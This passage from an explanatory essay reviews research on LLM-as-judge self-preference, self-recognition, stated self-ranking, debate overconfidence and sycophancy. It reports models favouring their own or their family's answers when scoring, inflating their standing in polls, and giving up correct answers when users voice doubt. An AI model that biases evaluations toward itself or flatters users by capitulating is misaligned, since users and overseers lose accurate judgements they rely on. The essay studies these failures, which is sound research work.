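A larger panel produced a less uniform result. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420 and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The questions covered facts, reasoning, current events, creative writing and practical instructions. The panel included two of the models in Karpathy's default council, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main condition, the judges saw the answers in random order, without the models' names.

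Most of the models scored their own answers higher than the other judges did, but several had gaps close to zero or below it. The gap is the model's score for itself minus the other judges' average score, with no adjustment for how harshly the model scores in general. This weakens what first looks like the best evidence that some models underrate themselves.

The judges differed markedly in severity, and the models with the highest-rated answers tended to be the harshest judges (the correlation between a model's generosity and the scores its answers received was −0.685). Margalit and colleagues note that their self-scoring gap cannot separate severity from stylistic preference or self-recognition. They adjusted for severity when they compared the models' overall rankings, which hardly changed, but they did not adjust the gap. A model with a negative gap may therefore be underrating itself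 or may be strict with every model.

The design could also have given each model an advantage on the questions it wrote. On average, though, the other judges scored a model's answers to its own questions only 0.04 points higher than its answers to other models' questions. Individual models varied more, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 0.41 points higher on its own questions and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.47 points lower.

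Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, did correct for severity. They work at K-Dense, which sells an AI tool for scientists, and they took 178 requests from its users. Nine models carried out each request with access to files, a command line and the web. Three judges inspected the files the models had produced and scored the 1,602 results from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models.

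Their measure compares two gaps. One is the gap between the score a judge gives itself and the average it gives the other models. The other is the same gap in the eyes of the remaining judges:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average for the rest) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' average for the rest)

In the published averages, Sol gave its own work 7.90 and the other eight models 5.06, a gap of 2.84. Taking the gap cancels the judge's overall severity. The remaining judges gave Sol 8.11 and the other eight models 6.09, a gap of 2.02. The first gap is larger by 0.82, or 0.83 using unrounded averages. The same calculation for Grok 4.5 gives +0.11, which Brueckner and colleagues consider negligible.

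Sol's raw score for itself was again lower than the scores the other two judges gave it (8.20 and 8.01). Yet it was the only judge that ranked itself first, because it gave Claude Opus 5 just 6.40, while the others gave Opus 8.29 and 8.15. Sol's scores were 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than the other judges' for Opus, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, but only 0.4 points lower for GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, and 0.2 points lower for itself. Sol ranked Luna second of the nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

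No human scored any of this work, so Sol may have been right to score Opus low even though the other two judges did not. There were also only three judges, and each scored every result once. But Sol also had the largest bias on the medical panel, which used a different task and different judges. The evidence of self-preference in these studies is therefore stronger for Sol than for any other current model.

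Panel judges usually rank and score answers partly by taste. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION*, instead measured self-preference when judges had a reference answer. Eleven open-weight models that answer questions about pictures produced 158,400 conversations, and all eleven marked the final answer in every conversation right or wrong, for about 1.74 million verdicts.

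To remove the effects of answer quality and judge leniency, the study took each judge's average mark for each model, subtracted the model's average across all judges and the judge's average across all models, then added back the overall average. The strictest judge marked 40% of answers correct and the most lenient marked 72% correct.

All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The smallest bias was 0.5 points, for Ministral-3-8B, and the largest was 12.9 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also gave the least accurate answers. In a sample of 400 conversations, the majority vote of the eleven judges agreed with human markers 96.0% of the time. The majority vote is therefore much better supported here than on the medical questions, where nobody has yet compared it with an outside standard.

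The average effect is small, probably because a reference answer leaves less to a judge's discretion. But some effect remains, which suggests that some judges do not rely wholly on the reference. A model that misread a picture when answering may misread it again when marking. A model may also be more likely to accept a loosely worded answer if it would have phrased it the same way.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements as the standard. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, they chose the better answer or declared a tie, and they explained their choices. Twelve models then judged the same pairs, with the answers presented in both orders.

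The test of self-preference used only pairs in which one answer came from the judge's own model or family. A judge showed self-preference if it chose that answer more often than both the annotators and a set of control judges did. This happened in nine of the twelve combinations of a judge and a related model. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, which depend more on taste than truthfulness does.

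The remaining three pairings show that judges often, but not always, favour their own family. They aren't evidence that any model underrates itself, since a judge with no clear preference for its family isn't necessarily biased against it. Many of the comparisons involve different generations of a family, and a judge may favour its own answers without favouring those of an older model in its family. Ten of the twelve judges also chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did, so a judge whose family writes long answers could appear to favour its family because it favours length.

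### Correcting for the quality of the answers

A whole panel can be wrong about an answer, so researchers have tried three other ways to tell whether a model ranks its own answer high because of self-preference or because the answer is good.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures a judge's bias as the score it gives its own answer minus a "gold judgement" of the same answer. If a judge gives itself 8 and the gold judgement is 7, the bias is +1. Because the gold judgement rises with the quality of the answer, a strong model no longer looks biased simply because its answers are better than its rivals'. But if the gold judgements come from a model that favours the same style as the judge, both scores rise and the difference between them doesn't show the bias. With scores, the subtraction also doesn't correct for severity, so a strict judge can get a negative result for the same reason Terra did.

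The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoids both problems because it uses human ratings and allows for the judges' severity. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the regression predicted, and also favoured answers from their own model families. The method assumes that the human raters and the judges are assessing the same thing. If a judge catches errors in code or medicine that the raters overlook, its better judgement can show up as bias in the regression.

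One of the nine judges had a negative bonus, which is stronger evidence of underrating than a low self-rank or a low raw score, but this is a single result on one set of answers.

The third way is the substitution test by Roytburg and colleagues, which replaces a judge's own wrong answer with another model's. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 60% of the time. If it prefers another model's wrong answer 55% of the time on the same questions, only 5 percentage points depend on whose answer it is. The other 55 points reflect how hard the questions are for that judge.

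After this correction, only about half of the statistically significant results remained significant. Self-preference is still present, but it is much smaller and less widespread than in the uncorrected results.

The studies by Ansari and colleagues, Brueckner and colleagues, and Teja and colleagues did not include such a substitute, so some of the bias they measured may come from shared mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy. It will write an answer that recommends the drug and, for the same reason, rank that answer above one that warns against it. Judges without this error will rank the answer lower, which produces a positive answer rank bias. But the judge might have ranked any other answer that recommended the drug just as high.

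Someone testing whether a model is partial to its own work should leave out shared mistakes, but someone running a panel can't ignore them, because the judge's vote moves a bad answer up the ranking whether the judge is partial to it or shares its mistake.

The substitution can also test for underrating, although the usual argument about self-preference gives researchers little reason to use it that way. Researchers would take questions that the judge answered correctly, and compare how often it rejects its own correct answer with how often it rejects another model's. If it rejected its own more often, it would be underrating itself, whereas equal rejection rates would mean it was bad at recognising correct answers from either model.

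So far, there is only weak evidence that any model reliably underrates itself. GPT-5.6 Terra has a negative score bias, but it strongly prefers its own answers when ranking. The Claude models also score their own consultations harshly without ranking them low. Margalit and colleagues found negative values but did not adjust them for severity. The three studies that did adjust for it measured 21 judges in total, counting Sol twice, and every judge favoured itself on average, though some only slightly. The best evidence is the negative bonus in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, but nobody has yet shown that it would hold on other questions or in a ranking.

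## Whether a model knows which answer is its own

A judge can rank an answer low out of modesty only if it takes the answer to be its own. On a blind panel, it can identify its answer only from the text. If it can't, a low self-rank reflects its assessment of the answer, not how it treats its own work.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text that others wrote. It is easy to confuse with familiarity, which is a preference for text the model finds probable. A model acting as judge may favour its own answer because it finds the wording probable, without identifying the answer as its own. Familiarity can therefore produce self-preference on a blind panel, but a model can only be modest about its answer if it recognises the answer as its own or a label identifies it.

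### Evidence that models recognise their own text

The idea that judges favour their own text because they recognise it goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. In separate prompts, they asked which was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones, but not from those of the two stronger models.

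All three models did worse when they saw one summary at a time. On average, GPT-4 put the probability that it had written a summary at 4% for its own summaries and 20% for Llama 2's.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples of the task. After 500 examples, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their preference for their own summaries also grew, roughly in line with their ability to recognise them. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes preference, though they accepted that a correlation couldn't prove it.

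The training rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the preference test also asked it to choose from a pair, so the model may have learned to choose its own summary whatever the question. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that training three newer open-weight models to recognise their own text also raised the rate at which they preferred it, by a median of 25 percentage points when they chose from pairs and 7 points when they judged texts singly.

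Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their authors, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences when the labels were swapped, favouring the summary labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for either model on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

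*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues on Llama 3 8B. The chat version recognised its own text, while the version without chat training did poorly. They also found a pattern of internal activity that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written any text they showed it, so a model's claim of authorship can change without any change to the text.

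### Choosing the best answer instead

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, based their test on the security questions that banks use to identify customers. They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help them recognise themselves. All ten models answered the questions without being told the purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

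No model consistently identified its own answer. The weaker models tended to pick answers by stronger models, and the stronger models tended to pick their own. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked each model which answer it preferred. When asked which answer they had written, the models seem to have chosen the one they judged best.

This could also explain part of GPT-4's 73.5%. People who compared the news summaries preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. If each model had simply picked the better summary as its own, GPT-4 would have scored above chance and Llama 2 below it.

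Correlations between recognition and preference are hard to interpret. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between the two in cases of harmful self-preference. Recognition may have caused the preference, but a correlation would also appear if the judge identified whichever answer it preferred as its own.

Some models in the study by Davidson and colleagues did have usable clues to which answer was their own. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment or an expression of excitement. With answers limited to 100 words, it picked its own answer 80% of the time when that answer opened this way, and 67% of the time when it contained neither such an opening nor a refusal. Command R+ picked its own answer only 37% of the time when the answer contained neither, which is worse than guessing.

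Finding one's own answer also gets harder as a panel grows. Davidson and colleagues modelled the choice by giving each answer a hidden score:

score of a rival's answer = random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

score of the model's own answer = random draw from a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation 1

The model claims the answer with the highest score as its own. If X is 0, it is guessing, and a larger X means better self-recognition. An accuracy of 73.5% against one rival corresponds to an X of about 0.89. If the scores are independent and all the rivals are equally easy to rule out, a model with the same X would find its own answer about 52% of the time on a panel of four and 35% of the time on a panel of eight. A judge as good as GPT-4 was in 2024 would therefore claim the wrong answer about two times in three on a panel the size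 of the medical one.

### Familiar wording

Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which shows how hard a model finds a text to predict. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a text has N tokens and p(i) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading everything before it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p(i) over all N tokens)

Suppose a judge reads two answers of four tokens each. It gives every token of the first answer a probability of 0.5, so the perplexity is 2, as if the judge were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. It gives the tokens of the second answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, for a perplexity of about 4.5. A judge that prefers familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity, will tend to rank the first answer higher, whoever wrote it.

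Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations in which people had already chosen between two models' answers. They first measured self-preference in eight models acting as judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. In one example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

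Three of the weaker judges had negative scores, which would mean that they underrated themselves, but this measure doesn't fully separate bias from quality. When people prefer a weak model's answer to a strong model's, the margin is probably smaller than when they prefer the strong model's, so a judge can miss it more easily. A weak model can therefore appear to underrate itself, and a strong one to overrate itself, even if neither is biased.

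The researchers then calculated perplexity for six of the judges. Most of them preferred answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexity values for GPT-4, so they couldn't test this explanation directly on the judge with the largest bias.

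A model's own text isn't always the most familiar to it, either. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' summaries of news articles with human ones and found that Ministral-3-8B tended to predict the human summaries more easily than its own. If the model judged by familiarity, it would often rank its own summary below the human one, and a user could mistake this for modesty.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences. All ten then scored the selections without being told which model had made each one. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple statistical classifier could identify the model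 behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

On a 7-point scale, Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than the others, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher. These gaps largely reflected how good the selections were and how severely each judge scored. The researchers excluded two judges that used only two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion, and corrected for quality and severity. The remaining eight judges then had an average self-preference of almost zero (+0.003).

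Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But perplexity depends on wording, and all the models used the same sentences. We would also expect this result if familiar wording causes much of the self-preference on ordinary blind panels.

### Tests on newer models

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model read texts by all ten and had to say whether it had written each one. Because only one text in ten was its own, a model could get 90% right by always answering no. Average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500.

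GPT-5, Grok 4 and the DeepSeek and Qwen models almost never claimed a text as their own, even when they had written it. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 decided not to claim a text because it wasn't certain. A model can therefore fail to claim its own text out of caution as well as because it doesn't recognise it.

When the models had to pick a text's author from a list of ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often linked good writing with these families. So a model from another family may well credit its own good answer to GPT or Claude.

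Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models single solutions to programming problems and asked each model whether it had written them. Accuracy was between 49% and 58% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. When the models chose between two solutions, most simply claimed the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own solution 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, whose code was usually shorter, but only 31.5% against GPT-5, whose code was usually longer.

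Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and other optional notes from the code and gave the variables neutral names. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to about chance, and Claude Haiku's preference for its own code disappeared. A classifier trained for the purpose could still tell most of the solutions apart, so the code still contained evidence of its author that the models didn't use.

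There is also evidence that some models recognise their own text. St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Again, models often identified the text they rated higher as their own. When they chose between two texts, their preferences explained between 61% and 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the kind of text. But the researchers estimated how well each model would do against a rival of equal strength, which should remove most of the advantage of picking the better text. Of the 23 model set-ups in this analysis, 17 still picked their own text from a pair reliably more often than chance. The results were weaker when models judged one text at a time, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

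*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports a stronger result for political analysis. Without any training for the task, Claude correctly attributed 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. Guessing "Claude" often would also raise the first figure, but Claude's overall score, which penalises false attributions, was 70.4%, compared with 20% by chance. Llama scored only about 24% on the same task.

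Newer models may be better still. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on identifying the human or AI author of a single text. Both models were on the medical panel, so the poor results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 may understate what the panel's judges could recognise. But identifying an author from style is only part of self-recognition, because the model must also know that the style is its own.

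*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model might also recognise its output by checking whether the text matches its earlier intentions, which leave traces in its internal activity. This could work within one conversation, but Karpathy's program sends the ranking request in a new one, where the judge has no such traces.

Self-recognition therefore varies with the model, the type of text and the other models being compared. The only way to find out whether a judge on a blind panel can recognize its own answer is to test that judge on answers like those the panel writes.

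### What author names change

Ansari and colleagues repeated their medical rankings on 200 questions with the author's name on every answer, so the judges no longer had to guess which was their own. The average answer rank bias fell by only 0.094 places, from +1.24 to +1.15, or about 8% of the bias measured blind on the same questions. Of the eight judges, only Claude Opus 5 showed a statistically significant fall after correction for multiple tests, and it was just 0.11 places.

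If the bias depended on judges knowing which answer was theirs, the names should have increased it. Ansari and colleagues conclude that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning that they share with the answer. The judges may instead have already recognised their own answers, in which case the names added no information. The weak results on self-recognition make this less likely, but the experiment can't rule it out.

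A name on an answer also helps only if the judge can name itself correctly. Opper's *Which model are you?* asked 30 models to identify themselves. Of the seven that answered Claude, only Claude Opus 4.8 was right. Claude Opus 4.6 answered that it was Gemini, and GPT-5.1 that it didn't know. This was a single round on a commercial platform whose instructions may have influenced the replies, but it suggests that a judge can read its own name on an answer and still not recognise the answer as its own.

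Chae and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by labelling selections "your own selection" or "another language model". Each judge scored the same selections under both labels. On average, the "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points out of 7, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Whether the judge had actually made the selection had no measurable effect.

A repeat of the experiment used research proposals scored from 1 to 10. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Judges can therefore be more lenient overall towards work they believe is theirs, yet slightly harsher on one aspect of it. These experiments scored one item at a time, so they don't show how far the same labels would move an answer in a ranking.

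The reputation attached to a name can also affect how a model judges an answer. In an informal experiment in 2026, three open-weight models reviewed 63 pieces of Python code, each in a correct and a buggy version, and decided whether to accept the code immediately or test it first. The experiment varied the name of the supposed author while keeping the code the same. When the instructions were in English, Qwen3.6-27B was 5.6 percentage points less likely to accept code under a Qwen name than under the names of other models it knew, and it favoured Claude names most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more cautious whenever the code had a name attached, but this effect was smallest for OpenAI names.

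GPT-5.6 Sol had generated all the code, so no reviewer was judging its own work, and Qwen's lower trust in its own family's name can't have come from faults in Qwen's code. The penalty also disappeared when the instructions were in Polish and shrank to 1.1 points when they were in Chinese. The experiment was small, and the reviewers answered without reasoning first, but it shows how displaying names to a panel could produce low self-ranks that reflect reputation rather than the answers.

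### When a judge mistakes its own answer for a rival's

Suppose model D is on a blind panel of four. Its answer is short and plain, while the others are longer and have headings. D ranks model A's answer first and its own last. In a new conversation, the user shows D the same four answers and asks which one it wrote, and D picks A's.

The user's records show that D ranked its own answer fourth, but D identified A's answer, which it ranked first, as its own. Its low self-rank is therefore not a sign of modesty. Other models make the same mistake. Claude Haiku, for example, identified GPT-5's code as its own in more than two-thirds of their pairs. If a judge always identifies its top-ranked answer as its own, none of its low self-ranks can be a sign of modesty, because in each case it has mistaken another answer for its own.

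D's later reply about which answer was its own is imperfect evidence of what happened during the ranking. D may not have considered authorship until the user asked, and may then have picked the answer that looked best, in which case the low rank reflected neither modesty nor vanity.

The rank does show that D preferred the other three answers. If the other judges also put D's answer last, D's answer rank bias is zero. If they all put it second, the bias is −2, because D ranked it two places lower than they did. That lower ranking affects the panel's result whether or not D identified the answer as its own. But neither outcome shows that D will criticise work it identifies as its own.

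The mistake also doesn't show that D would have ranked the answer higher if it had known the answer was its own. To test that, the user could repeat the ranking many times with D's answer marked as "your own", and then with the same mark on B's answer instead. If each answer rises when marked, D favours answers it is told are its own. If D's answer stays last even when marked, it may deserve last place, or D's training may have taught it to be modest about anything described as its own work.

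## Whether self-criticism is candour or a trained manner

People tend to believe a witness who admits something that damages his own position, and American courts have a rule based on this idea. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement ran so strongly against their financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. If a man tells a friend that he owes a neighbour $5,000 and then dies, the neighbour may be able to use the remark in court, because people rarely invent debts they would have to pay.

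Users who trust a model because it ranks its own answer low are justified only if the model can identify which answer is its own, loses something by ranking it low, is competent to judge it, and has no incentive to appear modest.

Judges on a blind panel often can't tell which answer is theirs, so many low self-ranks aren't admissions. Even a judge that recognises its own answer has nothing obvious to lose by ranking it low. In Karpathy's program, nothing happens to a model that ranks itself last. Its developer might lose a customer, but the model writes the ranking. Training models to produce answers that score well might have given them something like an interest in a good verdict, but that training is over by the time a user runs a panel, so no rank can change the reward.

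It is also less safe to assume competence in a model than in a witness. The man in the example knows better than anyone else whether he borrowed the money. A model judging its own answer in a fresh conversation has only the text to go on, as it does for every other answer, so its low self-rank is closer to an expert opinion than to an admission.

A model may have learned in training that modest replies earn better ratings. If so, its self-criticism is weaker evidence of candour, as it would be from a person who gains by sounding humble.

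The legal rule is also narrower than the everyday intuition. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, not the parts that blame other people. By the same reasoning, when a model ranks its own answer last, that is no reason to put extra trust in how it ranks the others.

The best defence of the argument does not rely on the judge having interests. If bathroom scales usually read two kilos too heavy and today show a low weight, the person standing on them is almost certainly light, even though the scales have nothing to gain. Most judges in controlled studies favour their own answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so most strongly on the medical panel. So if Sol ranks one of its answers seventh out of eight, that answer is probably weak, whether or not Sol recognises it as its own.

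The reply supports only the claim that a low self-rank is a warning about one particular answer. It doesn't show that Sol is a more reliable model or a better judge. It also requires someone to have measured the judge's bias on similar questions. If training had taught a judge to underrate its own work, its low self-ranks would be weaker warnings than they appear.

### What models say when asked where they stand

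In stated self-placement, unlike in blind ranking, the model is explicitly asked about itself. Opper, a company that runs public polls of language models, has asked this kind of question in some polls where the models vote once and in others where they read one another's replies and vote again.

In Opper's *Among these 8 models, what's your rank of intelligence, and why?*, six models ranked themselves in a field of eight. In Opper's *Evaluate yourself against the other models in the roundtable*, six models voted on whether they were the top performer in the group. The table shows their votes alongside those from the Opper poll of six models, in which four claimed first place. An arrow marks a vote that changed after the model read the others' replies.

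| Model | Place among six | Place among eight | Top performer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | Yes → No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 → 4 | No |
| Sonar Pro | 1 | not asked | No |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | not asked | 2 | not asked |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 3 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 4 | No |

GPT-5.4 chose third place out of six and fourth out of eight, the lowest place in the top half each time. It justified both as the most defensible choice without evidence about the other models. Choosing a place near the middle is a sensible way to avoid a large error, but it would produce the same answer however good GPT-5.4 was.

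Claude Opus 4.6 claimed first place in one poll and explained that a lower rank would be "performing false modesty". In another, it claimed second place and called this honesty, "not false modesty". The competitors were different, so both placements could be right, but it could have given the same explanation for either rank.

The models that changed their votes did so without seeing any new evidence of performance. Gemini dropped from first to fourth after Claude mentioned that a larger Gemini model would be stronger. Claude stopped calling itself the top performer after reading four replies that argued for humility, and cited that majority as a reason. Grok read the same replies and dismissed them as excessive caution.

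Even with the modest answers included, the models as a group placed themselves too high. Six models in a field of eight must have an average place of at least 3.5, which is the average if they take the top six places. They claimed an average place of 2.2 in the first round and 2.7 in the second. In the poll of six models, the true average had to be 3.5, but they claimed an average of 1.7.

These are single sessions with a handful of replies, and different wording might have changed the votes, so they are examples rather than measurements. Still, they show that the same model can sound vain or humble depending on the question and who else is taking part.

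### Confidence during debates

In a debate, a model's input identifies its own side and includes what the other side has written. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue about policy in pairs, with three rounds per debate. After every speech, each model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the bets of two well-calibrated debaters should add up to about 100.

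Before reading any opposing argument, the models gave themselves an average 72.9% chance of winning. By the last round, this had risen to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the 60 debates between different models, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning.

To test whether the models were confident because they thought they were stronger than their opponents, Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%.

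The models didn't bet more modestly in public either. When opponents could see the bets, the average opening bet was 63.5%, almost the same as in private.

Most models in the study were clearly overconfident, but Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a hint of underconfidence. Against a copy of itself, its opening bets averaged 43% in private and 35% in public, below the correct value of 50%. But each average comes from only 12 bets, which varied so much that even the 35% average is only about two standard errors below 50%.

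Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win cut the rise in their confidence from 10 or 11 percentage points to about 3. As in the polls, the wording of the request greatly affected how sure the models sounded.

The ten models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. A debate also gives a model a side to defend, which may make it more confident than it would be when ranking answers. Still, the result counts against the idea that models rate their work modestly when they can identify it as their own. These models could tell which speeches were theirs, and their confidence rose after they read their opponents' speeches.

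### What developers ask for

Developers' published guidelines call for models to be accurate rather than modest. If developers did train their models to be modest, a low self-rank might reflect only that training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic released the current version on 21 January 2026, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), and uses it in training. The company wants Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model that ranked a good answer last out of politeness would fail this standard, as would a boastful one. Anthropic rules out even the white lies that many people consider harmless, and counts deliberately vague answers given to placate someone as a breach of honesty.

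Anthropic wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". That describes a model that admits a fault when there is one and doesn't look for occasions to criticise itself.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI, too, is asking models to show doubt where there is reason for it.

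A developer's guidelines describe the behaviour it wants, which may differ from the behaviour its training produces. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic (too eager to agree with and please the user), although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

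OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that some training data reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty, and that models can become too agreeable when training relies too heavily on what people prefer. The same model could therefore be overconfident when it takes a test and far too quick to back down when a user criticises it.

Sycophancy explains self-criticism in conversation better than it explains a low self-rank on a blind panel, where no user has said which answer is bad and a sycophantic judge has no opinion to agree with. A model's general habit of criticising anything it recognises as its own could affect both, but the evidence from blind panels mostly suggests that models favour their own answers.

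### Criticism on request

A request for criticism can lead a model to report faults that aren't there. Karpathy's prompt requires each judge to look for weaknesses in every answer, including its own. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) tested whether models could find and correct mistakes while using software tools. Weaker models often classified a correct step as an error, which the paper calls over-reflection. Many also missed the real errors the researchers had inserted.

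On a panel, invented faults don't necessarily lower a judge's own rank, because the prompt asks for faults in all the answers. In an ordinary chat, the user usually asks about only one answer. A model that lists weaknesses in its own essay may have found real ones, or may have produced the list because the user asked for it. The user could check by making the same request about someone else's essay. If the model finds as many faults there, its list isn't a sign that it is especially harsh on its own work.

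Models also abandon correct answers when a user merely expresses doubt. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested this with trivia questions on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model answered, received one of four scripted challenges and answered again. Qwen changed 41.8% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama changed 43.1%. After the same challenges, the models corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers.

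Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be the share of questions it first answers correctly, c the share of those correct answers it gives up for wrong ones, and r the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × c

Suppose a model with Qwen's rates first answers 60% of questions correctly. Challenging every answer would correct 13% of the wrong ones, a gain of 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 percentage points, and turn 41.8% of the right ones wrong, a loss of 0.6 × 41.8 = 25.1 points. Its accuracy would fall from 60% to about 40%. At these rates, challenging the model helps only if its initial accuracy is below 13/(13 + 41.8), or about 24%.

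Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the result also depends on how much the model can write before giving its final answer. Lee challenged four small open models on their answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens for its reply, the challenges left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

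The longer limit gives the model room to work through the question again. With the shorter limit, it may have to rely mostly on the user's doubt. A user might call Qwen3-4B spineless after seeing only the short replies, or admirably self-critical after seeing only the long ones, although the model and the kind of challenge were the same.

All the models in these two studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact rates won't carry over to the large models on Karpathy's panel. The formula still applies because it only counts answers gained and lost. Interpreting a model's self-criticism requires knowing both how often it admits to a real mistake and how often it "admits" to one it didn't make.

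A model can also sound deferential while disagreeing, so the tone of a reply can conceal its verdict. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to users' false claims in five languages and found that even when models corrected the user, they tended to do so indirectly and to mix in agreement, especially in Hindi and Yoruba. A study of 300 people in the same paper found that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct false beliefs. A rank can't be ambiguous in this way.

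### Gemini's self-abuse

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots of the model berating itself after it failed to fix their code. In some, it repeatedly called itself a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on Gemini at Google, described this as an infinite looping bug that the company was trying to fix.

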